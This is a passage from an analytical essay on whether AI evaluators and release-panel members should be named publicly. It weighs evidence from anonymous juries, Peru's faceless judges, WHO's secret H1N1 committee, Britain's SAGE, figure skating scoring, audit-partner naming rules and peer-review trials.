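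It is unclear whether anonymity would make evaluators stricter or more lenient. Refusing to approve a model is a release panel's nearest equivalent to a conviction, the severe outcome in a trial. An anonymous panel might become more willing to refuse, as the mock jurors became more willing to convict. Or its members might work less hard, miss a flaw and approve a dangerous model. Working less hard could do more harm among evaluators than among mock jurors, because evaluators have to find much of the evidence themselves, whereas mock jurors received a prepared case.

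### How evaluators differ from jurors

The comparison with juries fits an outside release panel best, because the panel also hears evidence and reaches a decision. Evaluators are more like expert witnesses than jurors, so the comparison is weaker for them.

| | Jurors | AI evaluators and release panels |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Mostly random, from a large population | Organisations choose experts from a small field |
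| Length of service | Usually one trial | Often several models, sometimes by the same developer |
| Reasons | Usually a bare verdict | Evaluators write reports, but panels may announce only a decision |
| Screening | Both sides question them | The developer may vet evaluators, but usually nobody represents the public |
| Who knows the names | A court official and usually the judge | Their employer and, for embedded evaluators, the developer |
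| Review | A convicted defendant can appeal | There is no general right of appeal |

Random selection from a large population may be the most important difference. Suppose one adult in 10,000 in a large city has some connection to the defendant. The chance that a random jury of twelve includes such a person is about 0.12%, even before the lawyers question anyone. Now suppose 12 of the 60 experts on a public roster have worked for a developer. If an administrator draws seven of them at random to judge that developer's model, the chance that at least one has worked there is about 81%. Hiding jurors' names therefore rarely conceals a conflict of interest, while hiding the panel's names would probably conceal one unless somebody had screened the members first. Screening is also easier for a court, which can dismiss a juror who knows the defendant and call the next person.

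Repeated work strengthens the case for anonymity in one respect, because an evaluator may need the same developer's cooperation next year, while a juror who has convicted a gang member will probably never have to judge the gang again. But each new assignment is another opportunity for a leak. If an evaluator's name has a 5% chance of coming out during each assignment, and the risks are independent, the chance that it comes out at some point in ten assignments is about 40%.

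The public also has more reason to want evaluators' names than jurors'. Evaluators do the work repeatedly, so their record matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on their next report, whereas a juror will not serve on the next case.

Mangat proposes that anonymous juries be required to explain their verdicts, so that the public can debate them and each juror has to think the case through. He cites research in which jurors felt better informed and more confident in their verdict when they had to write findings. Some American courts have resisted requiring explanations because, in their view, juries must be free to follow their conscience as well as logic. Release panels have no comparable tradition to protect, and evaluation reports normally give reasons already. An evaluator could therefore meet Mangat's condition more easily than a jury, provided that the developer did not redact the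 reasons.

A trial also has two opposing sides, each with a motive to find jurors who favour the other. They can still ask potential jurors most of their usual questions when the jury is anonymous. A developer vetting an evaluator will look for people who might leak its secrets or treat it unfairly, but it has little reason to reject someone who is too friendly. An anonymous release panel would therefore need someone else to question its members on the public's behalf.

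Criminal appeals protect mainly against wrongful convictions. A convicted defendant can challenge the verdict, and may be able to obtain a juror's name by producing evidence of misconduct, but American prosecutors generally cannot appeal against an acquittal. Courts accept this because they consider convicting an innocent person the worse error. For a release panel, approving a dangerous AI model may be the worse error, but the people who would suffer may not learn of the mistake until the model has harmed them. A developer whose model is rejected will know at once and can argue for another hearing.

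### Peru's faceless judges

Peru once gave anonymity to professional judges, who resemble a standing release panel more than jurors do because they heard case after case. In 1992, President Alberto Fujimori's government hid the identities of judges in terrorism and treason trials. The country was at war with the Shining Path and Túpac Amaru insurgents, and insurgents had killed judges. The anonymous judges sat behind one-way glass, used equipment that distorted their voices, and signed their judgments with codes.

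One of these courts, a military tribunal, sentenced four Chileans to life in prison for treason. In *Castillo Petruzzi et al. v. Peru* (1999), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that the trial had been unfair and ordered Peru to hold a new one. Because the judges were "faceless", the defendants could not find out who they were or assess their competence. Peruvian law also forbade defendants to challenge the judges. The judges also belonged to the armed forces, which were fighting the insurgents.

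The ruling is not a clean test of anonymity, because the court found other serious faults, including a ban on cross-examining the police and soldiers involved in the interrogations, and might have condemned the trial even if the judges had given their names. A developer also does not have the same rights as a person facing life in prison, since a company that cannot sell a model for six months loses money rather than liberty.

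Still, the court's objections apply more readily to professional panels than to juries. Jurors aren't expected to have special competence, so a defendant loses little by being unable to check it. People rely on a release panel because its members are supposed to be experts. Secrecy also hid the Peruvian judges from defendants without making them independent of the armed forces that employed them. Similarly, hiding the members of a developer's internal release committee from the public wouldn't make them independent of the company.

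Peruvian defendants could not challenge their anonymous judges at all. Peru could have met part of the objection to anonymity by allowing such challenges without naming the judges. In American courts, lawyers can question an anonymous juror by number and ask for that juror's removal.

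## What is lost when evaluators are not named

Defendants before Peru's faceless judges lost several protections at once, because accountability serves several purposes. Holding AI evaluators and release-panel members accountable can expose conflicts of interest, let outsiders judge their competence, make them work harder, lead to sanctions for bad mistakes and let good evaluators earn a reputation. It also lets them object or resign in public. Some of these purposes require the public to know an evaluator's name, but for others it is enough that an employer or a fellow expert knows it.

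### Effort, and the decision that is easiest to defend

Evaluators may take more care if they expect to have to explain their work. But the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, concluded from a review of earlier research that accountability improves thinking only in some circumstances. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience that:

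- has views they do not know
- cares about accuracy
- cares more about how they reached the judgement than about what it was
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

An experiment that Tetlock published in 1983 shows why it matters when people learn that they will have to justify a judgment. Participants read the evidence in a criminal case, some with the incriminating evidence first and others with it last, and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Those who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify it made the same mistake, but those who knew from the start did not. The prospect of explaining themselves therefore seems to have changed how people took in the evidence, not just what they said about it afterwards.

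An evaluator with hundreds of transcripts to read could similarly settle on a view after the first ten. A rule that evaluators will be named a year later might prevent this if they know about it when they start. An unexpected leak would come too late to improve their work. But Tetlock's participants expected only to explain their verdict to another person, which an evaluator can do while staying anonymous to the public.

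Fellow experts also fit Lerner and Tetlock's conditions better than the public does:

| Condition | The public | Experts who review the work |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators know in advance | Yes, if the naming rule already exists | Yes, if the review is routine |
| Their views are unknown | Partly, though campaigners' views are often well known | Yes, if reviewers keep their views to themselves until the evaluator reports |
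| They care about accuracy | Some do, while others want a particular result | Usually |
| They care about the process | Less so after an accident | Yes, if they review the work before anyone knows how the model turned out |
| They are well informed | Rarely, especially when the developer has redacted the evidence | Yes, if they have the same access |
| They have a legitimate reason to ask | Yes | Yes |

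Accountability can also push people towards the decision that is easiest to defend. Lerner and Tetlock found that people who know what their audience wants tend to shift their views towards it, and that people who have already committed themselves look for reasons why they were right. An embedded evaluator who has to explain a finding to the developer knows which answer the developer would prefer. Publishing the evaluator's name would add a second audience with different preferences, which might balance the developer's influence or just make the evaluator more cautious.

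In Tetlock and Richard Boettger's research on identifiable losers, which Zamir and Engel cite, participants faced a decision much like a release panel's. They had to consider whether to allow a drug onto the American market when it would help some patients and harm others. Those who expected to have to justify themselves were more likely to postpone the decision or pass it to someone else. A named panel might likewise ask for another round of tests because nobody can blame it for being thorough. The delay is useful if the model is dangerous, but the panel would have reached the right answer for a poor reason and might delay a safe model for the same reason.

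### Competence, mistakes and reputation

Readers can seldom take AI test results at face value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results apply much beyond the settings in which researchers obtained them. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Somebody therefore has to judge what a result means, and readers need some way to tell how good that person's judgement is.

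When readers can't see the evidence, they most need to know who the evaluators are. On 5 November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the details would have shown other developers how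 to speed up too.

If METR had published all its data, a statistician could have repeated the calculation, and it wouldn't have mattered who did it first. Because the data were redacted, readers have to rely on what they know about METR, and perhaps about the people who did the work. Redaction and anonymity are therefore worse together than separately. Readers can check the evidence in an unsigned but complete report, or look into the people who signed a redacted one, but if a report is both unsigned and heavily redacted, they have only the organisation's name to go on.

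Punishing mistakes depends less on the public knowing evaluators' names. An employer can dismiss a careless tester whose name was never published, and a court or regulator can hold the organisation responsible. But if an organisation dismisses someone for inventing results and keeps the name secret, another may hire that person without knowing. To prevent this, future employers and any body that licenses evaluators need the name, but it does not have to be published.

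Some evaluators think that public names also protect against pressure. Forum AI assesses how models handle politics and breaking news, and its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* says that it uses no anonymous raters. Its experts have spent decades building public reputations, which the company argues makes "quiet capture, pressure, or expedient compromise materially harder". Zamir and Engel take the opposite view, that hiding people's names protects them from pressure.

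Naming evaluators can protect the independence of some and weaken that of others. A famous former diplomat has a reputation to lose and does not depend on one AI company for work, whereas a 26-year-old tester has little reputation to lose and may depend on developers for most future jobs. Forum AI is also promoting its own service, and offers no comparison between its experts and anonymous ones. And a good reputation protects independence only if the people who hire evaluators value independence. If developers choose their own evaluators, being known as easy to deal with could help an evaluator more than being known as independent.

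A reputation for accuracy would take a long time to build. Suppose a careful evaluator misses 10% of serious flaws, a careless one misses 30%, and a reader at first thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be either. If the evaluator then tests five seriously flawed models and misses nothing, the chance that they are the careful one rises to 78%, and after ten such models to 93%. Few people will test ten seriously flawed models in a career, and a flaw that everyone missed does not count against anyone until it causes harm. Readers can learn faster about an organisation, because it tests more models than any of its staff, so they may learn more from its name than from the tester's. But the organisation's record becomes less informative each time its best people leave.

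### Objecting and resigning in public

An organisation can object without naming its staff. When METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, it drew on its earlier research into how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to staff surveys. Readers could weigh that argument without knowing who drafted it. According to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo Research likewise has the right to explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

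These rights belong to organisations, so they are little use to someone who disagrees with their own organisation or panel. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, although its outside advisers had concluded almost unanimously that the evidence did not show that it worked. Three of the advisers resigned, and one of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called the decision probably the worst drug approval in recent American history. The protest drew attention because the committee's membership and advice were already public.

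If an anonymous adviser resigned, the public would not notice. To protest, the adviser would have to reveal that they had been a member, possibly in breach of a confidentiality agreement, and the organisation could decline to confirm it. The public could learn what the objection was from an unsigned dissent attached to the decision, but only if the organisation agreed to publish it. By contrast, people outside OpenAI already knew what the dismissed researchers' jobs were, so when the company disputed their account, the public at least knew that they had been in a position to see what they described.

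Some people, such as junior panel members, might anonymously put doubts in writing that they would not express under their own names. This helps if colleagues or an overseer will act on the doubts, but it does little when the objection is to the overseer.

### The World Health Organization's secret flu committee

The World Health Organization (WHO) withheld the names of the experts on its Emergency Committee to keep industry from approaching them, and later found that the secrecy had made people suspicious. The committee first met on 25 April 2009, as a new strain of H1N1 influenza (swine flu) spread from Mexico. WHO's director-general declared an international emergency on the committee's advice that day, and on 11 June she declared a pandemic with its unanimous support.

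A lot of money depended on that advice. Governments had ordered vaccines in advance, and declaring a pandemic could trigger production. When the virus turned out to be milder than many had feared, wealthy countries had more vaccine than they could use, and critics suggested that WHO had exaggerated the danger to benefit drug companies. They could not check whether committee members had ties to those companies, because WHO had published only the chair's name.

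The chair, the Australian virologist John Mackenzie, defended the secrecy in April 2010 before experts reviewing the response. *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Pandemic Flu Response* (Mara, 2010) reports his argument that WHO had kept the names secret partly to prevent conflicts of interest. He said that outsiders knew only his name, so drug companies could have approached only him, and none had.

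His argument has two weaknesses. He was the only member whom secrecy did not protect, and nobody approached him, so his experience does not show that the others needed protection. Companies also did not need a WHO list to know the members, because influenza is a small field and some members already worked with vaccine manufacturers.

In June 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that some scientists who had advised WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for companies that stood to profit from the plans. They criticised WHO for not making these ties public. The journalists could trace the advisers whose names WHO had published, but not the whole Emergency Committee.

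WHO named the committee when the emergency ended in August. WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* lists 14 members and one adviser. Four members and the adviser had declared links with drug or vaccine makers or their trade federation:

| Person | Declared interest |
|---|---|
| Nancy Cox | The trade federation helped to fund her research unit at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
| Arnold Monto | Current and past consulting for GSK, Novartis, Roche, Baxter and Sanofi, each worth less than $10,000, and a Sanofi Pasteur grant to his research unit for a vaccine trial |
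| John Wood | Contract research by his unit for several manufacturers and the trade federation |
| Maria Zambon | Contract work in her laboratory, funded by manufacturers |
| Neil Ferguson (adviser) | Consulting for Roche, Novartis and GSK Biologicals until 2007, worth less than $7,000 that year |

A fifth member, Claude Thibeault, advised the International Air Transport Association, whose airlines would lose money if the committee recommended travel restrictions.

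Wood and Zambon worked in public laboratories whose normal business included research for manufacturers, while Monto and Ferguson had personally earned consulting fees. WHO said that none of these interests was serious enough to exclude anyone from even part of the work, and that members had known about one another's interests. WHO may have been right, but for more than a year the public could not judge for itself. An outsider might have accepted Zambon's laboratory contracts but asked why somebody with current consulting work for vaccine companies was advising on a pandemic.

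The secrecy therefore gave members some protection from new approaches but hid the ties they already had. Zamir and Engel's distinction between outside pressure and direct conflicts of interest predicts this outcome. It is also not enough for members to tell one another about their interests, because several members of this committee had similar links and may have regarded them as normal.

The review committee, led by Harvey Fineberg of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in May 2011 that it had found no evidence of "attempted or actual influence" by commercial interests on WHO's advice or decisions, according to Zarocostas (2011), in *WHO processes on dealing with a pandemic need to be overhauled*. But it found that WHO had failed to manage possible conflicts of interest between its advisers and industry, and that its procedures were inadequate. WHO had also failed to acknowledge that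 some of the criticism was reasonable, particularly criticism of its inconsistent descriptions of a pandemic.

Fineberg's committee criticised the secrecy. WHO normally named its expert advisers only after they had finished, which suited a one-day consultation but not a committee that sat for over a year. The final report concluded that keeping the names secret had fed suspicions that WHO had something to hide, and recommended disclosing committee members' identities, backgrounds and relationships when they are appointed. WHO has since named emergency committees while they were still at work, including the one it convened over Covid-19 in January 2020.

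The review partly supports both sides. Its finding on influence is reassuring, although a subtle bias in favour of a familiar company would leave little evidence. We also cannot tell from the review whether companies would have pressured the members if WHO had named them in April 2009. The loss of public trust is easier to attribute to secrecy, since critics could point to the hidden names throughout the pandemic. An anonymous AI release panel whose members had done modest consulting for developers could make a sound decision and still lose public trust when someone published their names.

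### Britain's SAGE committee in 2020

Britain repeated much of this argument a decade later. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised ministers on Covid-19, and at first the government would not say who belonged to it. In April 2020 the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that this followed official security advice. He said secrecy would safeguard members' personal security and protect them from lobbying that might make it harder to give impartial advice.

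Later that month *The Guardian* obtained a list of people who had attended a SAGE meeting, including Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser. The prime minister's office said that he was not a member and had attended to listen and sometimes ask questions. Critics worried that scientists might speak less freely in front of him. The secrecy that had kept lobbyists away from the scientists had also kept the public from learning that a political adviser was in the room. The AI equivalent would be a release panel whose members are hidden from everyone except the developer's chief executive, who sits in on its meetings.

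The government published the list of SAGE participants on 4 May, leaving out two people who had not agreed to be named. Outsiders could now check which disciplines SAGE had and had not consulted. One of them, David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE that named its members and met in public. Neil Ferguson, the adviser on WHO's secret committee, had also been a member of SAGE, but his modelling had already made him well known.

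Some SAGE participants later suffered serious abuse. In June 2021 two men accosted Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer and SAGE's co-chair, in a London park. Jonathan Van-Tam, who was his deputy, told the public inquiry into the pandemic that he and his family had received death threats.

Vallance was therefore right that advisers could be in danger, but these cases do not show that publishing the list caused it. Whitty and Van-Tam had appeared in televised briefings, so people would have known who they were even if SAGE's membership had stayed secret. In 2021, *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about Covid-19, and 15% said they had received death threats. The sample was not random, and scientists with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply, but the survey suggests that speaking publicly about a bitter dispute can attract threats even without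 a published committee list. For an AI evaluator, giving interviews may be riskier than being named in a report's appendix.

### What one critic found from evaluators' names

In late 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman examined the independence of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, whose September letter called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses public information to trace links between their staff, boards, donors and the AI companies, and presents the result as a diagram.

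Many of the links came from people's biographies. Page Hedley, who runs an evaluation organisation called Guidelight, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. He then worked at a philanthropic fund associated with effective altruism, a movement that has financed much of the work on AI safety. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, had also been a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman argues that the links form a simple pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks whether readers would trust evaluators of oil companies with similar sources of money and staff.

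He could have found some of this without knowing any evaluator's name. Donations go to organisations, so their accounts and announcements may be enough to trace the money. But outsiders can trace staff moves only because particular people have public careers. If Guidelight had concealed who ran it, an outsider could not have learned of Hedley's time at OpenAI unless Guidelight chose to disclose it.

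Bak-Coleman doesn't show that any of these links changed a finding, and says he is concerned about the structure and public trust rather than anyone's intentions. His diagram also needs checking, since he made it with extensive help from AI and invited readers to report errors. A link between two organisations can mean anything from a current salary to a job someone left years ago. Former employees may also be harder on a company than strangers are, and they know where to look for problems.

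El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR says it accepts no funding from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, although former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind work there. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Anyone can use public names to raise such doubts, including officials who would rather not have independent evaluators. This is a drawback of naming people, but METR can answer criticism of a specific person more easily than vague suspicion of an unnamed team.

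Bak-Coleman judges METR by a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published the full details of a conflict. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. To apply the test, staff have to imagine how an outsider would react. Publishing evaluators' names lets outsiders judge for themselves, and they may disagree with the staff about what is reasonable.

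### Bak-Coleman's reading of AEF-1

People involved in the Forum replied privately to Bak-Coleman by pointing to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's conflict-of-interest rules are full of loopholes.

His best example concerns employment. AEF-1's checklist asks whether anyone working on an evaluation is also working for the developer or a direct competitor. It does not ask about people who have just left the developer, have recently finished consulting for it or hope to join it. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

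- One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the checklist recorded that nobody also worked there.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and appears among the contributors to its report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI among other developers. The report's checklist does not mention his earlier job.

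The wording he quotes supports his point about the specific question, but he goes too far in saying that an evaluator with a pending job offer could "still be considered independent". He also quotes a broader requirement that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A job offer from the company under assessment is a potential conflict, so an evaluator who concealed one would break this rule even though no checklist item mentions job offers. He links to METR's own disclosures of the job talks at Anthropic, so METR had told readers about them despite the narrow question.

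The broad requirement is weaker for past jobs. Evaluators have to decide for themselves whether a job that ended last year is "relevant", and someone who considers it ordinary experience may leave it out in good faith. A fixed period such as PNAS's removes that choice. Readers also learn little from an empty answer on a checklist. Adan and colleagues make a similar point about their own documents on African evaluations, where "not documented" means that nobody reported something, though it may still have happened. They add that AEF-1, designed for outside tests of developers' systems, did not fit all their cases well.

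Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 forbids the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid the developer's rivals from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an embedded assessor at OpenAI. He acknowledges that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control. Two American heart associations are stricter with the experts who write their guidelines. An expert with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the debate but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. Outsiders could discover the Goodfire investment from the names of the two companies, without knowing who would do the testing.

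Some of his other objections are to problems that a full list of testers would not solve. He argues that AEF-1 cannot stop evaluators from worrying about future access, and that it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The people who wrote the standard are named, so readers can see where its rules came from. Conrad Stosz, listed first among them in the bibliography of Kalkar and colleagues, is head of governance at Transluce and chairs the Forum. OpenAI has since chosen Transluce as one of its embedded assessors. People who know the work well are the obvious choice to draft such rules, but they were also writing rules for themselves, so readers have reason to look closely at what the rules leave out.

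The three employment examples also differ in how outsiders could learn of them. Readers could discover Hewitt's and Cunningham's earlier work because both men had put their names to the reports and described their careers online. But job negotiations are private, so naming the evaluator in talks with Anthropic would not have revealed the talks. Readers know about them only because METR disclosed them. Bak-Coleman refers to "one evaluator" without giving a name, so his readers still cannot tell how much of the assessment that person wrote.

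## What happened where the rules on naming changed

Bak-Coleman could trace evaluators' careers because their names were public, but we can't tell from that whether publishing names makes evaluations better. The best way to find out would be to compare the same kind of judgement with and without names. AI evaluation is too young to offer such a comparison, but the older fields of figure skating, company auditing, scientific publishing and central banking have each at some point changed what outsiders can learn about who judged or who said what.

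### Figure skating's scrambled marks

At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, a Russian pair narrowly beat a Canadian pair who many spectators thought had skated better. A French judge then said her country's skating federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians, apparently in return for Russian support for French ice dancers. She later withdrew the claim, but officials suspended her and gave the Canadians gold medals too.

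The International Skating Union, which governs the sport, had faced a similar scandal in 1998. This time it redesigned its scoring system and hid which judge had given which mark. Spectators still knew who sat on the panel and saw the marks in scrambled order, so the votes were secret but the judges were not anonymous. The union wanted to make vote-trading deals harder to enforce. If a Russian judge promised to support a French couple, the French could no longer check that she had done so, and had less reason to give anything in return. The change also prevented journalists and rival teams from checking whether she favoured Russian skaters.

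*Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2014) measured bias in skating judging after the rules changed. While each judge's marks were public, a researcher could test separately for two kinds of bias. If a Russian judge marked Russian skaters higher than her colleagues did for the same performance, that suggested national favouritism. If her colleagues also marked Russians higher whenever she was on the panel, that suggested vote trading, because they had no patriotic reason to do so.

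The reform made this separation impossible, but the judges' names were still public and the panels changed from one competition to the next. Zitzewitz could therefore compare how skaters scored with and without a judge from their own country on the panel. The difference, which he calls the compatriot-judge effect, combines favouritism and vote trading. If a compatriot on a panel of nine adds 0.9 points to her own mark for a skater, and each of her eight colleagues adds 0.1, the average mark rises by 1.7 ÷ 9, or about 0.19. It would rise by the same amount if she added 1.7 points and her colleagues added nothing, so nobody can tell from the average alone whether judges traded votes.

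The compatriot-judge effect grew by about 20% after the reform. Secrecy may still have reduced vote trading, with favouritism rising by more because judges no longer feared exposure. The union also replaced the whole scoring system and had a computer choose at random which judges' marks counted, so nobody can be sure how much of the change was due to secrecy, but the reform as a whole did not achieve what the union wanted.

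In 2016 the International Skating Union voted to go back to showing which judge had given each mark. After the 2018 Winter Olympics, it suspended two Chinese judges for favouring Chinese skaters, and anyone who doubted the decision could look up the marks those judges had given.

Who appoints the judges may matter as much as who can see their marks. Before the reforms, figure skating judges who favoured their compatriots were more likely to be sent to the Olympics, whereas biased ski jumping judges were less likely to go. National federations chose the skating judges, while ski jumping judges were chosen centrally. A release panel appointed by developers could have the same problem, even if its votes were secret.

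### The partner behind a company's audit

Auditors have more in common with AI evaluators than skating judges do. A company pays an accounting firm to check its accounts, and the firm writes a report for investors who cannot see most of the evidence. The firm usually hopes to keep the client. A senior member of the firm, the engagement partner, leads the work, but for decades American audit reports named the firm and not the partner.

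Researchers cannot observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of trouble in the accounts that the auditor approved. One common sign is discretionary accruals. An accrual is an amount that a company records before any money changes hands, such as a sale the customer has not yet paid for. Managers have to estimate some accruals and can use them to make the company's finances look better. Researchers predict how large a company's accruals should be and treat a large gap between the predicted and reported amounts as a sign of manipulation.

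The United Kingdom made partners sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies in the year before and the year after the rule, with companies in the United States and other European countries as controls. In one comparison, based on 2,104 observations, discretionary accruals fell by 4.1% of a company's assets relative to the controls. Fewer companies seemed to be straining to meet earnings targets, and auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they express reservations about the accounts. Audits also became significantly more expensive.

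Posner's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* reproduces a passage from the paper that gives several reasons why signing might have helped. Earlier experiments had found that auditors who felt more accountable worked harder, looked for more persuasive evidence and made more cautious judgements about fraud. But one found that accountability improved performance only among people with both good knowledge and good problem-solving ability. Partners normally have both, but a junior AI tester might not, and so might feel the extra pressure without doing better work.

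The British evidence is a weak basis for saying that names improve audits, because the result may depend on which countries are used as controls. The rule took effect during a financial crisis, when companies had unusual losses to record and auditors had unusual reasons for caution. Comparing British companies with foreign ones corrects for this only if the crisis affected both groups in the same way. *The facade of accountability* (2025) used four European countries that had adopted signatures earlier as its controls, and found the opposite of the earlier result. Discretionary accruals in Britain rose after the rule, as did "real" earnings management, in which managers change business decisions to improve the accounts, for example by cutting research. The paper attributes this to companies using the signature as a symbol of rigour while partners still depended on clients' fees.

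The American rule took a different form because accounting firms objected to signatures. In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, which regulates American auditors, suggested that partners sign their audit reports. Firms replied that partners already cared about their reputations and that a signature would expose them to lawsuits. They also thought it would make a team's work look like one person's. One large firm suggested naming some of its leaders as well, to show the whole firm took responsibility.

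At the end of 2015 the PCAOB settled for having audit firms name the partner on a separate form, which it publishes on its website. The firm still signs the audit report, and it has up to 35 days after the report first appears in an official filing to submit the form. The PCAOB chose this deadline so that most investors would know the name before they voted on whether to keep the auditor. It kept the name out of the report partly to avoid adding to partners' legal liability.

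*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audit quality and fees rose significantly in the rule's first year, and that auditors finished sooner. Because accounts can improve for reasons unrelated to naming, *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared companies affected by the rule with companies it should not have affected, or should not yet have affected.

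The researchers began with American companies whose auditors reported between 31 January and 29 June 2017, the first five months of the rule requiring a form that named the audit partner. One control group was 167 companies that had already identified their audit partner in recordings or transcripts of shareholders' meetings, so the form should have made little difference to them. The researchers found these companies by searching the websites of the 1,500 companies in a large share index. A second control group was companies whose auditors had reported in the seven months before the rule began. The researchers also used British companies, whose audit partners had been signing reports since 2009.

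| Compared with | Audit quality | Audit fees |
|---|---|---|
| The same companies a year earlier | Two measures improved and one got worse | Rose |
| Companies that had already named the partner | No clear change on eight of nine measures | Rose about 4% more |
| Companies that reported just before the rule | No clear change on eight of nine measures | No clear change |
| British companies | No clear change on either measure tested | No clear change |

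Most of the improvement therefore disappeared once there was a control group. The one exception was how promptly companies recorded bad news in their earnings. This could be luck, because if the rule had no effect and the nine tests were independent, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. The result held against both American control groups, which makes luck less likely, though the two comparisons share many companies.

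This study was large enough to show that any effect on discretionary accruals was probably smaller than the fall of 0.041 that Carcello and Li reported in Britain. In the comparison with companies that had already named their partner, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. American partners already faced lawsuits and penalties from a strict regulator, so a name on a form may have added little. A form may also lack the psychological effect of signing a report. The data cannot show which explanation is right, and they cover only the first year, whereas the clearest evidence of a bad audit, a company's admission that its accounts were wrong, typically takes two or three years to appear. Accruals did fall at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of being sued, but other measures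 of quality did not consistently improve at those companies.

If American partners changed little because they were already accountable, naming AI evaluators could have more effect, since no regulator can fine a careless evaluator. If they changed little because hardly anybody reads the form, listing AI evaluators on an obscure web page would achieve equally little. Such a list might still help over time. Investors can use the American form to see all the public companies that a partner audits, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less willing to invest in a company if its audit partner had another client that had corrected its accounts. But they also cite early market data showing no significant trading around the time the names came out.

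European law allows auditors' names to be withheld when publishing them would be dangerous. The European Union's 2006 audit directive required audit partners to sign their reports, but let member states withhold a signature from the public in exceptional circumstances, if disclosing it could create an "imminent and significant threat" to anyone's personal security. Regulators must still know the name. Britain's Companies Act 2006 lets a company omit the name from published copies if it has reasonable grounds to expect a serious risk of violence or intimidation and notifies the government. Naming is the default under both laws, but the British one lets the audited company decide whether to make an exception. A similar rule for AI would leave that decision to the developer.

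### Signed and unsigned peer reviews

A journal can test anonymity more rigorously than a regulator because its editors can randomly choose which referees to name. A financial crisis or a new scoring system is then unlikely to explain differences between the named and anonymous referees.

Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, tested the effect of naming reviewers at the *BMJ*. They sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and chose at random who would be asked to be identified to the author. Two editors, who did not know which reviewers had been asked, scored the reviews of 113 papers on a scale of 1 to 5. Anonymous reviews averaged 3.06 and identified ones 3.09. The confidence interval for the difference ran from identified reviews being 0.12 points worse to 0.19 points better, so any effect on quality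 was small. The two groups also took about the same time and made similar recommendations about publication. But 35% of those asked to be identified declined to review, compared with 23% of the others.

In *Open peer review*, Walsh, Rooney and colleagues (2000) found a more favourable effect on quality at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. They asked reviewers whether they would sign their reviews, and 245 (76%) agreed. They then randomly assigned 408 manuscripts to signed or unsigned review by these reviewers. Signed reviews were better and more courteous, and took longer to write. Reviewers who signed were also more likely to recommend publication.

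The two trials dealt with reluctant reviewers differently. In the *BMJ* trial, people could refuse after hearing that the author would learn their name, so the trial measured how many reviewers the journal would lose. The psychiatry journal excluded the quarter who were unwilling to sign and then randomly assigned the rest, so its results describe only people who were comfortable with signing. Those who refused might have written blander reviews if the journal had forced them to sign.

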